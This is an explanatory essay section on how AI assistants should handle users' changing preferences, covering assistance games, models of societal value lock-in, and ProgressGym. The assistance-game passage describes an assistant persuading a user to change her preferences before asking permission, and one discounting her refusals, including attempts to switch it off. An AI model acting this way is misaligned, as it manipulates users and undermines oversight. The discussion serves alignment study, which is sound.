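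The assistant can also confirm a change before acting on it. It might tell the user that she has ordered burgers four times in a row and ask whether her goal has changed or she has just had a busy month. Asking is worth the interruption before the assistant cancels a standing instruction, but not before it moves a restaurant up a list. If it asks too often, she will start saying yes to make the questions stop.

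A profile that Alice can read and correct would let her find mistakes the assistant has no reason to look for. An entry such as "Cares less about health since June" would help her more if it also showed that this conclusion rests on four orders, three of which followed the assistant's own suggestions. The assistant could also use this information to give less weight to choices it had prompted. But a profile can influence the person who reads it, and a detailed record of Alice's changing wishes would be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them.

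### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical form of Russell's proposal that a machine should start out uncertain about what people want. A person and a machine act in turn, and both get the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with a probability for each function she might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches what she does.

This gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to sign Alice up for a weekly box of vegetables. It assigns a 60% chance to her valuing this at 10 and a 40% chance to her valuing it at −10. Signing her up has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant lets her decide, she accepts when the value is 10 and refuses when it is −10, so the expected value is 6. For the same reason, the assistant has a reason to let her switch it off.

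The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant learns. At 95% certainty, signing her up is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5. If her annoyance at being asked reduces the value of asking by 1, the assistant should stop asking. This is sensible when preferences are fixed, because certainty based on enough evidence is usually justified. But if Alice's preferences can change, an assistant that assumes they are fixed may stay 95% certain long after it has become wrong, and go on ordering vegetables that she throws away. An assistant that allowed for change would let its certainty fall over time. At 80%, asking is worth 8 and signing her up is worth 6, so asking would be worth the annoyance again. In this respect, changing preferences strengthen the case for a machine that keeps consulting people.

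Influence weakens the guarantee, which works because the preferences Alice has when she answers are the ones that count. If the assistant's reward depends on what she wants when the box arrives, it can get more than 6 by first persuading her to love vegetables, which makes the box worth 10 for certain. It will still ask her permission, but only after changing the preferences that determine her answer.

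Scoring the assistant by Alice's original preferences removes that motive but creates a different problem. If her preferences have changed, a refusal is better evidence of what she wants now than of what she wanted at the start. The more the assistant attributes her refusals to later changes, the less reason it has to obey them. That is right when someone has asked in advance to have their later orders ignored, as Ulysses did before he was tied to the mast, but it is alarming when someone is trying to switch the machine off. Whoever writes the reward for an assistance game therefore still has to choose between Alice's earlier and later preferences.

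### When everyone has an assistant

A lag that does little harm to one person could matter more if a whole society shared it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind published in July 2026, simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. Each person has a position on 60 values, of which 20 matter only within a local group. People pick up values from their neighbours, explore a little at random, and adapt to a changing social environment. Each assistant estimates its user's values with the same rule as Alice's assistant, and also pulls the user towards that estimate.

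If norms move at a steady speed v, a person ends up behind them by

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ),

where w is how quickly she adapts to her surroundings, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is its learning rate, which corresponds to K. With the paper's default values, she would be 0.04 units behind without the pull and 0.08 with it. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce the lag to 0.048.

The person may not notice that she and her assistant are both falling behind, because they agree with each other. The paper calls this a trust trap. In the model, people use an assistant less when its estimate differs from their own values, but that difference is only v/λ, or 0.02 at the default settings, so use would stay above 99%.

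The researchers also simulated sudden changes in norms. Populations under a weak pull from their assistants recovered fairly quickly, while those under a strong pull could stay badly adapted for the rest of the run. Recovery was slowest when a strong pull combined with slow learning. In an extension where people's values also shape the social environment, people's delay in adapting slows the change in norms. If people and institutions respond to each other equally fast, norms move at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce without the assistants' pull, and at a third of that speed with it, using the default settings.

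The paper proves that, under steady change, a stronger pull always makes people worse off. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the assistants know only what their users valued in the past, so their pull can only hold people back. The model leaves out other things a real assistant might do, such as explaining why norms are changing or introducing its user to people who disagree with her.

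A more serious objection is that the model scores people by how closely they match the current environment, so someone who rejects a new norm of persecuting a minority counts as badly adapted. The researchers acknowledge this, and say that an attachment to older values might protect people against some catastrophes. The objection also applies to their proposed remedy of weakening the pull and speeding up learning whenever a user falls behind, because a system would have to know which way society ought to be going.

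### Feedback loops that entrench opinion

Assistants could also hold a society back by repeating its own opinions to it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps receiving new evidence of her own and tells a shared chatbot what she believes. The chatbot combines the answers, and everyone adjusts her belief towards the result. People mistakenly treat the chatbot as an independent source, so each counts her own evidence again when it comes back to her.

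Whether this matters depends on trust. If N − 1 people use the chatbot, λ₁ is the weight it gives each of them, and λ₂ is the weight each of them gives it, the group almost certainly settles on a false belief when

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

Each trip from the people to the chatbot and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by this amount. If the amount is more than 1, that weight grows until new evidence can't shift anyone's view. With 100 users, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. A large population doesn't always meet the condition, because people may give less weight to a source that combines more opinions.

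The researchers then had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people who consulted an authority about four topics from a debate forum. The authority, played by the same model, knew only what the 100 had told it. On each of the four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale over 200 rounds. Nobody in the simulation received outside evidence, so it shows what a closed loop can do but not how strong such loops are in practice.

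To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a free website. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, this variety fell with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, variety was lower after updates in all six versions of the analysis, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

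This evidence is suggestive at best. People may bring different tasks to a new version, and the variety of subjects they write about isn't the same as the variety of their opinions, since a thousand people could discuss abortion and all disagree. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised trials, which companies could run on their own chatbots and outsiders could run with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's replies.

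### Learning from moral history

If today's values contain mistakes, a system that tracks them perfectly will repeat those mistakes. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to learn how values have changed in the past. They collected texts from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on texts from each century, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the time. They then used a questionnaire to measure each model's values on 19 dimensions.

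They set three tasks. In Follow, a system has to match each century's values as they arrive. In Predict, it has to match later centuries' values before seeing them. In Coevolve, the system also influences the simulated people, and the score depends on how close they come to the values of later centuries. The simplest method trains the system again at each step. The others extend past changes into the future, using a simple (first-order) or a more elaborate (second-order) formula. With direct preference optimisation, and with each century's training building on the last, the scores were:

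| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train again each century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Extend the changes, first-order | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extend the changes, second-order | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Keeping up with changing values without extrapolating did best even at prediction, the task extrapolation was designed for. The second-order method did best when the system could influence people. But the differences were small, and training on a reward model instead changed the ranking of the methods. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

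It is also doubtful that the simulated people represent real people of their time. Llama 3 was trained on a vast amount of modern text before the researchers trained it on medieval books, and their own evaluation suggests that the models only partly reflect historical trends. The texts span nine centuries, but almost all are in English, and in most of those centuries few people could write, so they are limited evidence for any general law of moral change.

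Predict and Coevolve both reward closeness to whatever people valued later, although the researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. An assistant in Germany in 1925 would have scored well by anticipating the values of 1938 and leading its users towards them. Historical data can show how values changed, but judging whether the change was progress requires a separate moral argument.

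### Stable rules or continual updating?

The models of lock-in have conflicting implications for developers. In the Google DeepMind model, assistants do less harm if they learn from their users faster. In the model of belief, the loop disappears if the chatbot stops learning from its users, because λ₁ is then zero. They conflict because the Google DeepMind model treats users' opinions as the target, so the danger is old information, while the model of belief treats them as evidence about something else, which the chatbot has contaminated. A developer who could separate what people had worked out for themselves from what the chatbot had told them could make the chatbot learn faster without strengthening the loop.

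As long as nobody can reliably make a system keep up with changing values, stable rules have an advantage. A rule against deceiving users doesn't weaken when a million users come to enjoy flattery, and an organised group can't shift it by flooding a company with feedback. People can also plan around a fixed rule, which is hard when a system's standards may change next month.

But a fixed set of values can also make people more alike. In another extension of the Google DeepMind model, assistants learn partly from their users and partly from values the developer has written down. Suppose two groups sit at +1 and −1 on some question, and the developer's values sit at 0. If the assistants learn equally from both sources, each group moves halfway to the middle under the default settings, even if the groups never meet. The people who write down the values also have the blind spots of their time.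 Values written down in 1850 would have protected some practices that almost everyone now condemns.

A system would avoid some of these problems by updating different things at different speeds. An assistant can revise its estimate of Alice's taste in food every week, and its estimate of her values over months, after checking with her. The rules about how it may influence her should change even more slowly, and not in response to her behaviour, because they are meant to protect that behaviour from manipulation.

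One way to revise those rules is to ask the public. The Google DeepMind paper cites an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which researchers trained a model on principles that came from public deliberation. The model showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. Developers could repeat the exercise every few years, so that the rules change when people decide to change them. Participants would probably have been using AI assistants in the meantime, which could have influenced their views, so the organisers would need to record their reasons as well as their votes and include some people who don't use an assistant.
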